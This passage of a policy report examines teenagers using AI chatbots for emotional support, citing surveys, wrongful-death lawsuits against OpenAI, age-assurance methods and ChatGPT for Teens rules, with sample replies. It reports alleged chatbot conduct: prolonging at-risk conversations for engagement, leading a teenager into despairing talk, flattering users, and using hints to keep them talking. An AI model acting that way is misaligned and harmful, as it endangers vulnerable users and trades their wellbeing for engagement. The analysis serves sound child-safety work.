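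A provider can reasonably plan for between an eighth and a third of American teenagers having used a chatbot this way at least once. The surveys differ on gender. McBain and colleagues found about twice the odds of use among girls and young women, whereas Bickham and colleagues found that American boys more often used chatbots to socialise and express emotions. The differences by race are clearer. In the Pew survey, 21% of Black teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers.

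In a survey by McClain and colleagues, 58% of parents were not OK with teenagers using chatbots for emotional support, the only one of eight uses that a majority opposed. Only 18% were OK with it, although the figure was 30% in households earning less than $30,000 a year. When asked whether their own teenager used chatbots, 51% of parents said yes and 28% weren't sure.

### Why the risk may be greater

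People learn many of their social skills during adolescence. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22, cites research showing that identity and social skills develop largely through relationships. It raises the question of which of these skills might weaken if young people habitually talk to a chatbot about their feelings. The developmental research is about adolescents, but applying it to chatbots is an inference. None of the surveys followed minors over time to see whether their skills changed.

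The evidence on flattery comes from adults. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approving replies made adults less willing to apologise after a quarrel. The harm could be greater for a fourteen-year-old who is still learning how to make up with a friend. But she will also see the friend at school the next morning, and the friend will probably tell her what she did wrong. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller for teenagers than for adults, and nobody can tell which from the adult data.

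Some teenagers notice that chatbots flatter them. One girl told Hopelab that a chatbot picks up your tone and tries to please you, and wondered why anyone used to that would seek out a person who might argue back.

Younger teenagers may also trust chatbots more. Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,458 pupils and found that those in grades six to eight, typically aged 11 to 13, viewed AI more favourably as a wellness tool than older pupils did and used it more often for social and emotional support. The finding about use conflicts with two national surveys. McBain and colleagues found more use at older ages, and in the Common Sense Media survey the share of AI users who had discussed their feelings rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. The national surveys are better evidence on how use changes with age, because Myers and colleagues covered only eight campuses and 53% of eligible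 pupils responded. The national surveys don't contradict the finding about attitudes, but pupils who view AI favourably won't necessarily believe a particular piece of bad advice.

Young people's secrecy about using chatbots for advice is well documented, but the 63% who had told no one about it may still have told somebody about the problem itself. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot. In all three countries that Bickham and colleagues studied, more than half of the teenagers had also discussed the same topics with parents or peers.

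Secrecy is riskier for a child than for an adult, because a child often depends on someone else to notice that something is wrong and book an appointment. In a passage quoted by Psychiatric News, McBain and colleagues write that privacy may help young people get around stigma but is risky if no clinician or trusted adult knows. Secrecy also makes chatbots' failures harder to find. Of the children who had used chatbots, 17% told Common Sense Media that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those had told a trusted adult about the latest incident.

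The evidence on whether chatbots will displace friends and adults is mixed. In the Common Sense Media survey, 56% of children said they would go first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among the least happy children, 16% chose a chatbot. Hopelab cites Rithm Project research in which nearly half of the teenagers who used AI for emotional support turned to it more often than to people. Displacement may therefore be rare among teenagers in general but common among those who already rely on a chatbot.

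In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. These figures cover all uses of AI, including homework, and Common Sense Media says that one survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children use AI more. One of Hopelab's interviewees, a young adult rather than a child, described becoming irritated when friends didn't answer as fast as the chatbot, which is a plausible way for AI use to make people lonely.

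Evidence about romantic and sexual conversations comes mostly from companion products. CHC, a children's mental health organisation in California, summarises an earlier Common Sense Media survey in which about one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships, which included friendship and conversation practice as well as romance. None of the surveys of general-purpose assistants measured how often minors have romantic or sexual conversations. Anthropic found little such roleplay with Claude, but that finding can't be used to estimate the rate among minors because Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. Providers can act without knowing how common these conversations are, since hardly anyone argues that a chatbot should have a sexual conversation with a child.

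The last reason, that a child may depend on the adults who are causing the problem, gets less attention than it should. Surgo Health, a research company, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 and classed 9% of those who used AI as "emotionally entangled superusers". According to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, this group included many who felt put down by their parents or had experienced violence at home. Young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in the group.

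Those results include adults up to 24 and do not show which came first, but they matter for design because many safeguards for minors rely on a parent. If a boy writes that his father hits him, telling him to talk to his parents is useless, and telling the father what he wrote could put the boy in danger. The assistant needs to suggest another adult, such as a school counsellor, a relative the boy trusts or someone at a children's helpline. The problem is milder for a girl whose parents are kind but exhausted, but she may still not want to add to their troubles.

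### The lawsuits over minors

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of their son's safety (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

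OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said in a statement quoted by Bloomberg's Metz that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

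The two accounts are compatible on one point, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still continue a conversation that it should have handled differently after the first few. It is harder for a designer to decide what the chatbot should have done instead. Ending the conversation, as the complaint suggests, might have left a boy in crisis with nobody to talk to. Alerting an adult would have been another possibility, and after the suit OpenAI announced alerts for parents when it determines that a teenager may be in distress.

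In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Coordination lets one court handle the questions the cases share. The plaintiffs' motion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes eight of the cases. Two concern minors who died, Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The others concern adults, so the litigation as a whole is not specifically about minors.

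A third family sued in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations representing them, says that Mathias Habib was 15, was at the top of his class and had no history of mental health problems. The complaint alleges that over three months ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him he could not live a good life. If that is accurate, the case shows a weakness in safeguards that look for distress, because a teenager who asks whether life has meaning may sound curious throughout, and most who ask are just curious.

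By December 1, 2026, the Habib case was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

On October 14, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media. The states' suits could affect more users than the families' cases, because a state can seek changes to the product as well as money.

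The complaints are weak evidence of how common such harm is. Lawyers choose the passages that support their case, and families whose children were helped by a chatbot have no reason to sue. Tech Justice Law also says that the coordinated claims concern the design of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The cases could add a detailed record of how safeguards performed over months of one teenager's conversations, which OpenAI's published tests do not provide.

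### The case for letting teenagers use it

A teenager who wants a therapist usually has to ask a parent first. Hannah Kemp of Surgo Health told MindSite News that opening ChatGPT is much easier than working out what the insurance covers and raising the subject at home. She gave this as a reason why young people with the most barriers to care turn to a system that wasn't built to provide it, which she considers a problem. But those barriers would remain if the chatbot refused to answer.

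Teenagers also have questions they won't ask an adult. A girl told Hopelab that she asks chatbots about her body because "I don't feel like there's any judgment there." In the Common Sense Media survey, 57% of the children who used AI had asked it about their health or body. Most would still rather ask a trusted adult first, but 12% of all the children surveyed would start with a chatbot. Some of the help is ordinary. One boy was nervous before an important football match, and his father kept telling him to focus on the game. The chatbot gave him steps for calming down, and he said they worked.

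Young people mostly report that the advice helps. Besides the 92% in the RAND study, 65% of the pupils surveyed by Myers and colleagues believed that AI had helped them or a friend, while 9% reported a harmful experience. RAND's researchers warn that the 92% may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter, and adults in the earlier experiments also preferred the flattering replies. Hopelab reports that more than two-thirds of the young people in the Surgo Health research who used AI for mental health concerns found it helpful, but MindSite News reports that about half rated the support as neutral to negative. Respondents can also call advice helpful when it helped only a little.

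A better test would be whether the chatbot brought the young person closer to other help. Of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support. Chatbots did not fail all of the other 61%, since a boy who is nervous about a match, for example, doesn't need mental health support. Surgo Health's figure is more worrying because it concerns people who were struggling and felt they needed support. In 41% of those cases, the chatbot did not suggest professional help.

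Refusing access would affect some teenagers more than others. Black teenagers use chatbots for emotional support more than White teenagers do, and parents in the poorest households are the most accepting of it. Neither survey shows why, but scarce or expensive care is probably part of the reason. If so, a ban would be hardest on families who have few other ways to get help.

### Whether minors should have access

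Common Sense Media takes the strictest position of the organisations discussed here. Its 2026 report, *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI*, states that "AI companionship is not safe for anyone under 18." The statement concerns companionship, so it does not rule out using a chatbot for homework or asking it about exam nerves. Mathias Habib's father goes further in the statement released with his lawsuit, where he accepts that AI may help to cure cancer but asks what purpose there is in letting it talk to children at all.

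OpenAI favours adapted access, which lets teenagers use a version of ChatGPT that behaves differently for them and gives their parents some control. It has an obvious commercial interest in this approach, since teenage users may later become subscribers. Some people without that interest have reached similar conclusions. McBain and colleagues recommend that parents and clinicians ask young people about their chatbot use and help them form realistic expectations. In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, clinical psychologists Moore and Kelly and child psychiatrist Dvir (2026) stress that general-purpose chatbots were never validated for mental health support, but they still focus on giving clinicians and parents guidance on safer use.

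The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for US psychologists, also recommended safeguards rather than a ban in its June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents. It asked developers for age-appropriate default settings and limits on simulated relationships, and it encouraged uses that support healthy development. In a second advisory that November, it warned people of any age against relying on chatbots in place of professional care.

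These positions overlap. Common Sense Media and the psychologists both want to keep chatbots from acting as a teenager's friend or partner, and adapted access can include a complete ban on that. They could still disagree about a girl who doesn't want a companion but writes to a chatbot every evening about her parents' divorce. Each message is a reasonable request for advice, but after a month the conversations may have become the kind of companionship that Common Sense Media considers unsafe. A rule based on the topic of a single message cannot distinguish advice from companionship, so a provider would have to look at the pattern of use.

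Whether banning emotional conversations with minors would help depends on what teenagers would do if a chatbot turned them away. A ban would help if most of them talked to a friend or a parent instead, but if they talked to nobody, it would remove the one place where they mention the problem. The surveys support both possibilities, since most children prefer talking to people but a minority, often the unhappiest, do not. Until someone tests this, refusing all such conversations looks like the riskier choice, because it would also turn away teenagers who may be suicidal.

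Adapted access protects minors only if its safeguards work for the users who most need them. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's safeguards failed such a user. But a ban depends on technology too, because a provider can turn away only the minors it recognises. A thirteen-year-old who gives a false birth date would keep the adult version, with none of the protections designed for minors.

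## Working out which users are under 18

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. The simplest is to ask for a birth date, but a child can enter a false one. Other methods require more information, such as a record of when the user is on the app, a selfie or a passport. Adults have to supply this information too, because a provider can't identify children without checking every user to some degree.

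### What each method catches and misses

Asking users for their birth date requires almost no data, but it misses children who give a false date to get the adult version.

Age prediction uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, so it can catch children who lied about their age at sign-up. According to Brooks (2025), in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*, Google's model uses signals such as what people search for and which categories of video they watch on YouTube. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that searches posts, captions and comments for birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades, and scans photos and videos for visual signs of age. Prediction is likely to miss children whose habits resemble an adult's or whose accounts are too new to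 show any habits. It can also mistake adults for minors, such as a forty-year-old woman who has gone back to college and asks for help with algebra every afternoon.

Facial age estimation requires a selfie but not a name. It can catch a child whose account history looks like an adult's, but it is least reliable near age 18, because people just under and just over 18 look alike. The US standards agency NIST evaluated such software in 2024 and found that no algorithm was clearly best. Performance varied with image quality, age, sex and country of birth, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. Some groups of adults will therefore fail the selfie check more often than others and have to provide a document.

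A passport or driving licence gives an exact birth date, and comparing its photo with a live selfie makes it harder to use somebody else's. This is the most accurate check, but it requires the most sensitive data and excludes adults who have no valid ID. It also confirms only the identity of the person who completes it, so if a family shares an account, someone else may be using the chatbot later.

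Apple or Google can send an app an age signal showing that the account holder is under 18, without the developer seeing an identity document. The app can receive this signal before a child sends any messages. However, the signal is only as accurate as the age on the store account, so a child using a tablet registered to a parent will be identified as an adult.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, and planned to extend it to the EU some weeks later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed four signals: account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics users discuss. Topics are probably informative, since a user who mentions a chemistry test and her parents'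 divorce in the same evening is quite likely to be a teenager. Using them also means that what people confide to ChatGPT can affect which version they get.

When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer teen version. It has not said how confident it needs to be. Taken literally, the rule would put nearly every new account in the teen version, because new accounts have no history.

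Since August 18, the teen version of ChatGPT has been a separate experience called ChatGPT for Teens. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users there if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can change, so an account may move to the teen version even after a year in the adult one. If it does, the account stays open, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

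OpenAI verifies ages through an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and in Italy it may require both. It deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account, so adults don't have to prove their age again, but no later prediction will correct a mistaken verification.

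In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but other users have to check whether their account offers the option. For a while, the phone apps also showed the option to people who couldn't use it. Biometric Update, a trade publication, objected that OpenAI called Persona's service "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometric.

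OpenAI has published no error rates for its age predictor. The best-known figure, that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The same report said about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. Together, these figures imply that about 12 million minors were classified as adults, but this may be too high, because teenagers who state their real age get the teen version regardless of the prediction. The 12% figure also dates from March at the latest, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the model.

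The miss rate, the share of minors the system fails to identify, is hard to interpret without the share of adults it wrongly flags. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version, which show that this error happens but not how often. In one audit, accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version, which is evidence of misses. OpenAI may find its own miss rate hard to measure because the teenagers who matter most for it have hidden their age.

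The harm from misclassifying a teenager as an adult depends on what the adult version allows. The 12% figure became public because OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" with erotic text chats, which its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed. In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. If it launches the mode with the same error rate, teenagers misclassified as adults will also have access to erotic chats.

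### What other providers do

| Assistant | Minimum age | If the provider suspects a minor | How an adult can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | Moves the account to the teen version | Selfie or ID, through Persona |
| Claude | 18 | Disables the account | Selfie, ID or digital ID app, through Yoti |
| Gemini | None, but a parent must switch it on for under-13s | Applies Google's protections for under-18s | Selfie or ID |
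| Meta AI on Instagram and Facebook | 13 | Applies teen protections, or deactivates the account if the user seems under 13 | Selfie or ID |

Anthropic restricts Claude to adults because it believes younger users are at greater risk from conversations with chatbots. Users affirm at sign-up that they are 18 or over. If a user later mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. The company was also developing a second classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* now refers more broadly to "indicators of minor activity". Users whose accounts have been disabled can get them back by passing an age check run by Yoti, an outside company. Yoti deletes the data as soon as it has checked the user's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

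The Claude app also uses age signals from app stores. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result, and the app turns away anyone the store identifies as under 18. Anthropic can't correct a mistake in the store's records. A twenty-year-old whose father entered the wrong birth year when he set up the family's accounts may have to ask him to fix it.

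Under a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, Anthropic may also ask some users with flagged accounts for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A spokesperson said the check applied to a small subset of users and allowed them to appeal instead of losing their accounts.

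An adults-only rule gives teenagers a reason to hide their age. If a sixteen-year-old writing about self-harm mentions her age to ChatGPT, she moves to a version with more protection, but if she tells Claude, she may lose her account. A provider with an adults-only rule should finish responding to a crisis and connect the user with another source of help before permanently closing the conversation.

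Google lets children under 13 use Gemini only if a parent turns it on in Family Link, its parental-control app. This option is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google advises parents to explain that Gemini is not a friend or a place to discuss personal problems and secrets. In most countries, children aged 13 or over can hold their own accounts and end a parent's supervision at any time, though Google notifies the parent.

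After that, protection depends more on Google's age estimates, which the company has used in Europe since 2020. Kroeber-Riel (2025) writes in *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* that when a user declares that they are an adult, a model checks the claim against their account information, and baseline protections stay on until Google is confident that the claim is true. YouTube runs its age model regardless of the birth date the user has given.

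Meta applies different rules to its assistant and its AI characters. In a January 2026 update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The pause covers users who gave a teenage birth date and users who say they are adults but who Meta suspects are teenagers. Both groups can still use the Meta AI assistant, with protections for their age. Teenagers whom Meta fails to detect can therefore still use the characters, which are closer to a companion product than the assistant is.

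In May, Meta extended its detection of teenagers to Instagram in Brazil and 27 EU countries, and to Facebook in the United States. Anyone who tries to change a birth date from under 18 to over 18 has to show ID or pass Yoti's facial age estimation. Meta has published no accuracy data either. In August, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general to strengthen its age detection on Instagram and Facebook, which still needed a court's approval. If the court approves it, an independent auditor would review Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states.

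### Missed teenagers and misplaced adults

An age predictor typically gives each account a score for how likely its owner is to be under 18, and the provider chooses the threshold score at which an account moves to the teen version. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and at a middle threshold the predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It misses 10 minors and puts 45 adults in the teen version, so a third of the 135 people there are adults.

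The table compares this with a higher and a lower threshold. All the error rates are invented.

| Score needed to move an account | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75 | 25 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Low | 97 | 3 | 135 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more minors and flags 36 more adults, or about two adults for each minor. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 7 more minors and flags 90 more adults, or about 13 adults for each minor. The ratio rises because the last few minors have the accounts that look most like an adult's.

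An adult wrongly placed in the teen version will probably notice and can correct the mistake by verifying their age. If 30 of the 45 adults do so, the adult share of the teen version falls from a third to a seventh. A missed fourteen-year-old gets no message and may be happy with the adult version, while his parents don't know the protections are off. Nearly all complaints will therefore come from adults, and a provider that adjusts its threshold in response to them will gradually miss more children. OpenAI also has a financial reason to avoid flagging adults, because it shows no adverts in accounts it treats as under 18.

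A fairly low threshold is reasonable when flagged users only get a more restricted chatbot, because adults can correct their own cases. It is harder to justify when flagged users have their accounts disabled. An adults-only service also probably has fewer minors. If only 20 of its 1,000 users were under 18, the middle threshold would catch 18 of them and flag 49 adults, so 73% of the people locked out would be adults. Such a service needs a more precise predictor, or a grace period in which flagged users can verify their age before they lose access.

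The totals also combine minors of all ages. Missing a thirteen-year-old is worse than missing someone who turns 18 next week, so providers should measure and publish their miss rates by age.

### Objections to checking

Predicting users' ages involves profiling everyone, including adults. Brooks says Google's method collects no additional data because it uses signals already associated with the account. Reusing that kind of data is still a concern, because someone who told ChatGPT about a divorce did not do so to have their age estimated. OpenAI accepts objections by email, but the main way for users to stop the predictions is to verify their age with another company, Persona, by showing it their face or ID.

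People also worry about what happens to the images afterwards, and SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention policies. Deleting images promptly and sharing only a pass or fail result, as Yoti does, limits what a breach could expose. Google's *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond* goes further, describing a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. Another source still has to establish the person's age, but the chatbot company learns nothing else about them. This privacy matters especially for emotional conversations, since many people confide in a chatbot because nobody they know will find out, and a request for a passport could stop them from doing so.

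Kroeber-Riel warns that universal verification would shut out people without IDs. Accepting a selfie instead helps most of them, but not if a provider requires both. Selfie checks are also least reliable for people aged 18 or 19, who look most like minors and may not have a passport or driving licence yet. ChatGPT's approach is better for them than Claude's, because adults who can't prove their age can still use the chatbot.

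For most adults wrongly identified as under 18, the teen version is an annoyance, because OpenAI's restrictions cover sexual and romantic roleplay, graphic violence and depictions of self-harm, which everyday tasks rarely involve. A thirty-year-old who wants to talk about an assault has more to lose if the chatbot becomes guarded. Verifying her age will restore the adult version, but she may not feel up to doing that at the time, so the teen version has to be good enough to help her too.

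Strict checks could also push teenagers towards less careful services. Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". It offered no data and has an interest in seeing its rivals accept the same limits, but the concern is reasonable, particularly if the other app is a companion product with no age check. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, makes a similar argument for having a teen version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. She says teenagers will use AI anyway, and that the alternative is a less safe product. Her argument works only if teenagers find the teen version useful enough to stay.

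Meta favors a law requiring app stores to verify age and pass it to every app, so that teenagers can't avoid the check by switching apps. Google's Kroeber-Riel argues that each service should be responsible because it knows what it is offering, just as a shop, and not the credit card company, checks whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. Each position serves the company's own interests, since Google runs an app store and Meta doesn't. In the meantime, a chatbot provider can use the store's signal where there is one and keep running its own age prediction for children whose store account has the wrong age.

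## Setting behaviour and parental controls for teen accounts

Once a provider treats an account as a teenager's, it can change the rules for what the model says, the app's settings, and how much the teenager's parents can control or find out. The rules and settings apply to every teen account, but parental controls apply only to families that set them up, so they can't compensate for a model that handles teenagers badly. OpenAI accepts this, and its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, has said she wants the chatbot to be safe "even if you don't use parental controls" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*).

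### What ChatGPT may say to a teenager

OpenAI added a section on users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025, after showing a draft to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and sources of help, avoid both talking down to teenagers and treating them as adults, and make clear what they can expect. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers, so the section mainly settles which principle takes priority when two conflict.

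The first version of the rules already told models to avoid immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy with teenagers, according to CDO Magazine. OpenAI tightened the rules in August 2026. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, quotes much of the new wording. The table pairs the main rules with invented examples.

| Rule for under-18s | Something it excludes | Something the model can still do |
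|---|---|---|
| No romantic language | "Goodnight, my love" | Talk about a crush on a classmate |
| No suggestion of personal feelings for the user | "I missed you today" | Tell the user that their own feelings make sense |
| No claim to consciousness or sentience | "I get lonely too" | Explain how a chatbot produces its replies |
| No implied body or physical presence | "I'm sitting right beside you" | Ask who could come and sit with the user |
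| No first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic | Playing the user's lover or attacker | Help with a battle scene for an English assignment |
| No help in hiding symptoms from a trusted caregiver | A cover story for missed meals | Help the user tell the caregiver |

Lauren Jonas of OpenAI told reporters that the model also shouldn't call itself a friend. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the team had listed the cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already called emotional over-reliance a "really common thing" among young people.

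The rules cover how the model describes itself, which is only one of the reasons people keep talking to a chatbot. In the Jessie experiment, the most effective way to keep people talking was to hint at something left unsaid, which involved no claim to feelings. A model could follow every rule in the table and still keep a teenager up past midnight with such hints. A provider that wants to discourage dependence in teenagers should ban them too.

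OpenAI also asks for extra care with self-harm, graphic content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Extra care should not mean refusing to discuss these subjects. According to the headline of Ortutay's article, ChatGPT for Teens does not talk about sex or suicide. A model that followed this rule literally would turn away a girl with a question about contraception and a boy who has just written that he wants to die. OpenAI's own description asks the model to suggest safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to find trusted help offline. If the danger is immediate, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

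On October 29, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, honesty, helping people decide for themselves, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update changed some default behaviours and retired most of the detailed style guidance. The retired guidance could have included a rule about tone.

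The under-18 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec seem to have survived its update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. None of the sixteen headings in that comparison concerns minors. The evidence is therefore indirect, and anyone building on the rules should check the dated text. The new guidance on using memories and earlier conversations as context matters for teenagers because something they wrote in a bad week could shape replies for months.

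### A crush on the chatbot and a fight with a parent

Suppose a user writes, "I think I've got a crush on you. You're the only one who gets me." A reply to an adult might read:

> I'm glad these conversations have helped. I'm an AI, so I can't love you back, but there's nothing silly about getting attached to something that listens. Is there anyone you used to talk to like this? If you'd like to start dating again, we could talk about what's been putting you off.

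A reply to a fourteen-year-old might read:

> You don't need to be embarrassed. Plenty of people get a crush on a chatbot, because it always answers and never gets fed up. I'm an AI, though, so I don't have feelings for you, and I can't be your boyfriend or girlfriend. It sounds like you want someone who gets your jokes and doesn't laugh at the serious stuff. Who at school or at home comes closest to that? You could try telling them one small thing you've told me.

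Both replies are honest about the AI. The teen reply also leaves out "I'm glad", which most adults would read as politeness, because it suggests a feeling about the user. It addresses embarrassment first, since a teenager who has just confessed a crush may take any other opening as a rejection and tell nobody about the next crush. It then steers her towards one small conversation with someone she already knows, and leaves out dating advice because she is fourteen and hasn't asked for it.

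Now suppose a user writes, "Mum went through my phone and read my messages. I screamed at her. I hate living here." A 24-year-old who has moved back home might get this reply:

> She shouldn't have read your messages, and it's reasonable to tell her so. She may find that hard to hear while she's still thinking about the screaming, so you might want to deal with that first. If you're staying for a while, you could agree some rules about your phone and your room. If you'd rather move out, I can help you work out what you could afford.

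A fourteen-year-old should get a different one:

> Having someone read your messages feels awful, and it makes sense that you were furious. I've only heard your side, so I don't know why she looked. Could she have been worried about something? You can say sorry for screaming and still tell her it hurt. But first, do you feel safe at home? If anyone there hurts or scares you, it isn't your fault, and you could tell a school counsellor or call a children's helpline. If you do feel safe, I can help you work out what to say to her tonight.

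The adult has a strong claim to privacy, and his mother has no duty to supervise him. A fourteen-year-old also deserves privacy, but her mother is responsible for her and may have had a good reason to look. In the teen reply, the chatbot therefore asks about the reason before judging the mother. Because the girl can't move out, the chatbot doesn't suggest it and asks whether she is safe at home.

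The model would face a harder request if the girl next said that her mother had found messages about not eating and asked for help convincing her that they were a joke. The model should decline to write the excuse and offer to help her explain what is going on. The rule protects disclosure only to a trusted caregiver, so if the girl's mother mocks her weight, the model should ask which other adult she could talk to, perhaps an aunt or the school nurse, before it sends her back to her mother.

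### The settings in ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a mode of the ordinary app. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI switches on for teen accounts. Much of it concerns homework, but several features affect emotional conversations.

The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. Locking it makes sense because the teenagers most drawn to harmful material would be the most likely to turn it off. But if the filter wrongly blocks a sixteen-year-old who is trying to describe an assault, she can't change the setting and may not want to ask her parents to do it. The model has to be able to discuss what happened to her without producing graphic material.

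The app shows break reminders more often to teenagers than to adults. According to The Next Web, the reminders also tell teenagers that they are talking to an AI and needn't reply immediately. The message about replying addresses a problem specific to teenagers, who are used to friends taking offence at a slow reply. The message about talking to an AI probably helps less, since a girl with a crush on ChatGPT already knows it is an AI. It might help more with a thirteen-year-old who has started to wonder whether the chatbot gets sad when she logs off.

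Another reminder warns teenagers before they upload private or sensitive images. This could help a boy who is about to send a photo of himself to ask whether his body is normal.

New users see five pop-up screens. The first four introduce the experience, learning, image-making and personalisation. The last covers wellbeing, with a message that ChatGPT "takes extra care with sensitive topics" and may suggest a break. It comes after an invitation to choose a colour and voice that match "your vibe", when many teenagers will already be tapping through. The onboarding would be a good place to tell them in two sentences what could trigger an alert to a parent and what the parent would see.

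The personalisation options have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky, who write for the Youth AI Safety Institute, point out that a teenager can make the chatbot more "friendly", "warm" and "enthusiastic", and they show these options on a test account with parental controls active. OpenAI says simple customisation makes the app feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship. Torney and Radesky reply that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally regardless of how the model is instructed to describe itself.

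The research on adults gives them partial support. In the MIT trial, people talked for longer with the more expressive voice but ended up no worse off than with the neutral one. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a machine-like tone did not weaken the effect of flattery, so a colder chatbot could mislead a teenager just as badly about a quarrel. It would be sensible for OpenAI to remove warmth-increasing settings from teen accounts, and little would be lost because the default tone is already friendly. OpenAI would still need to work on sycophancy.

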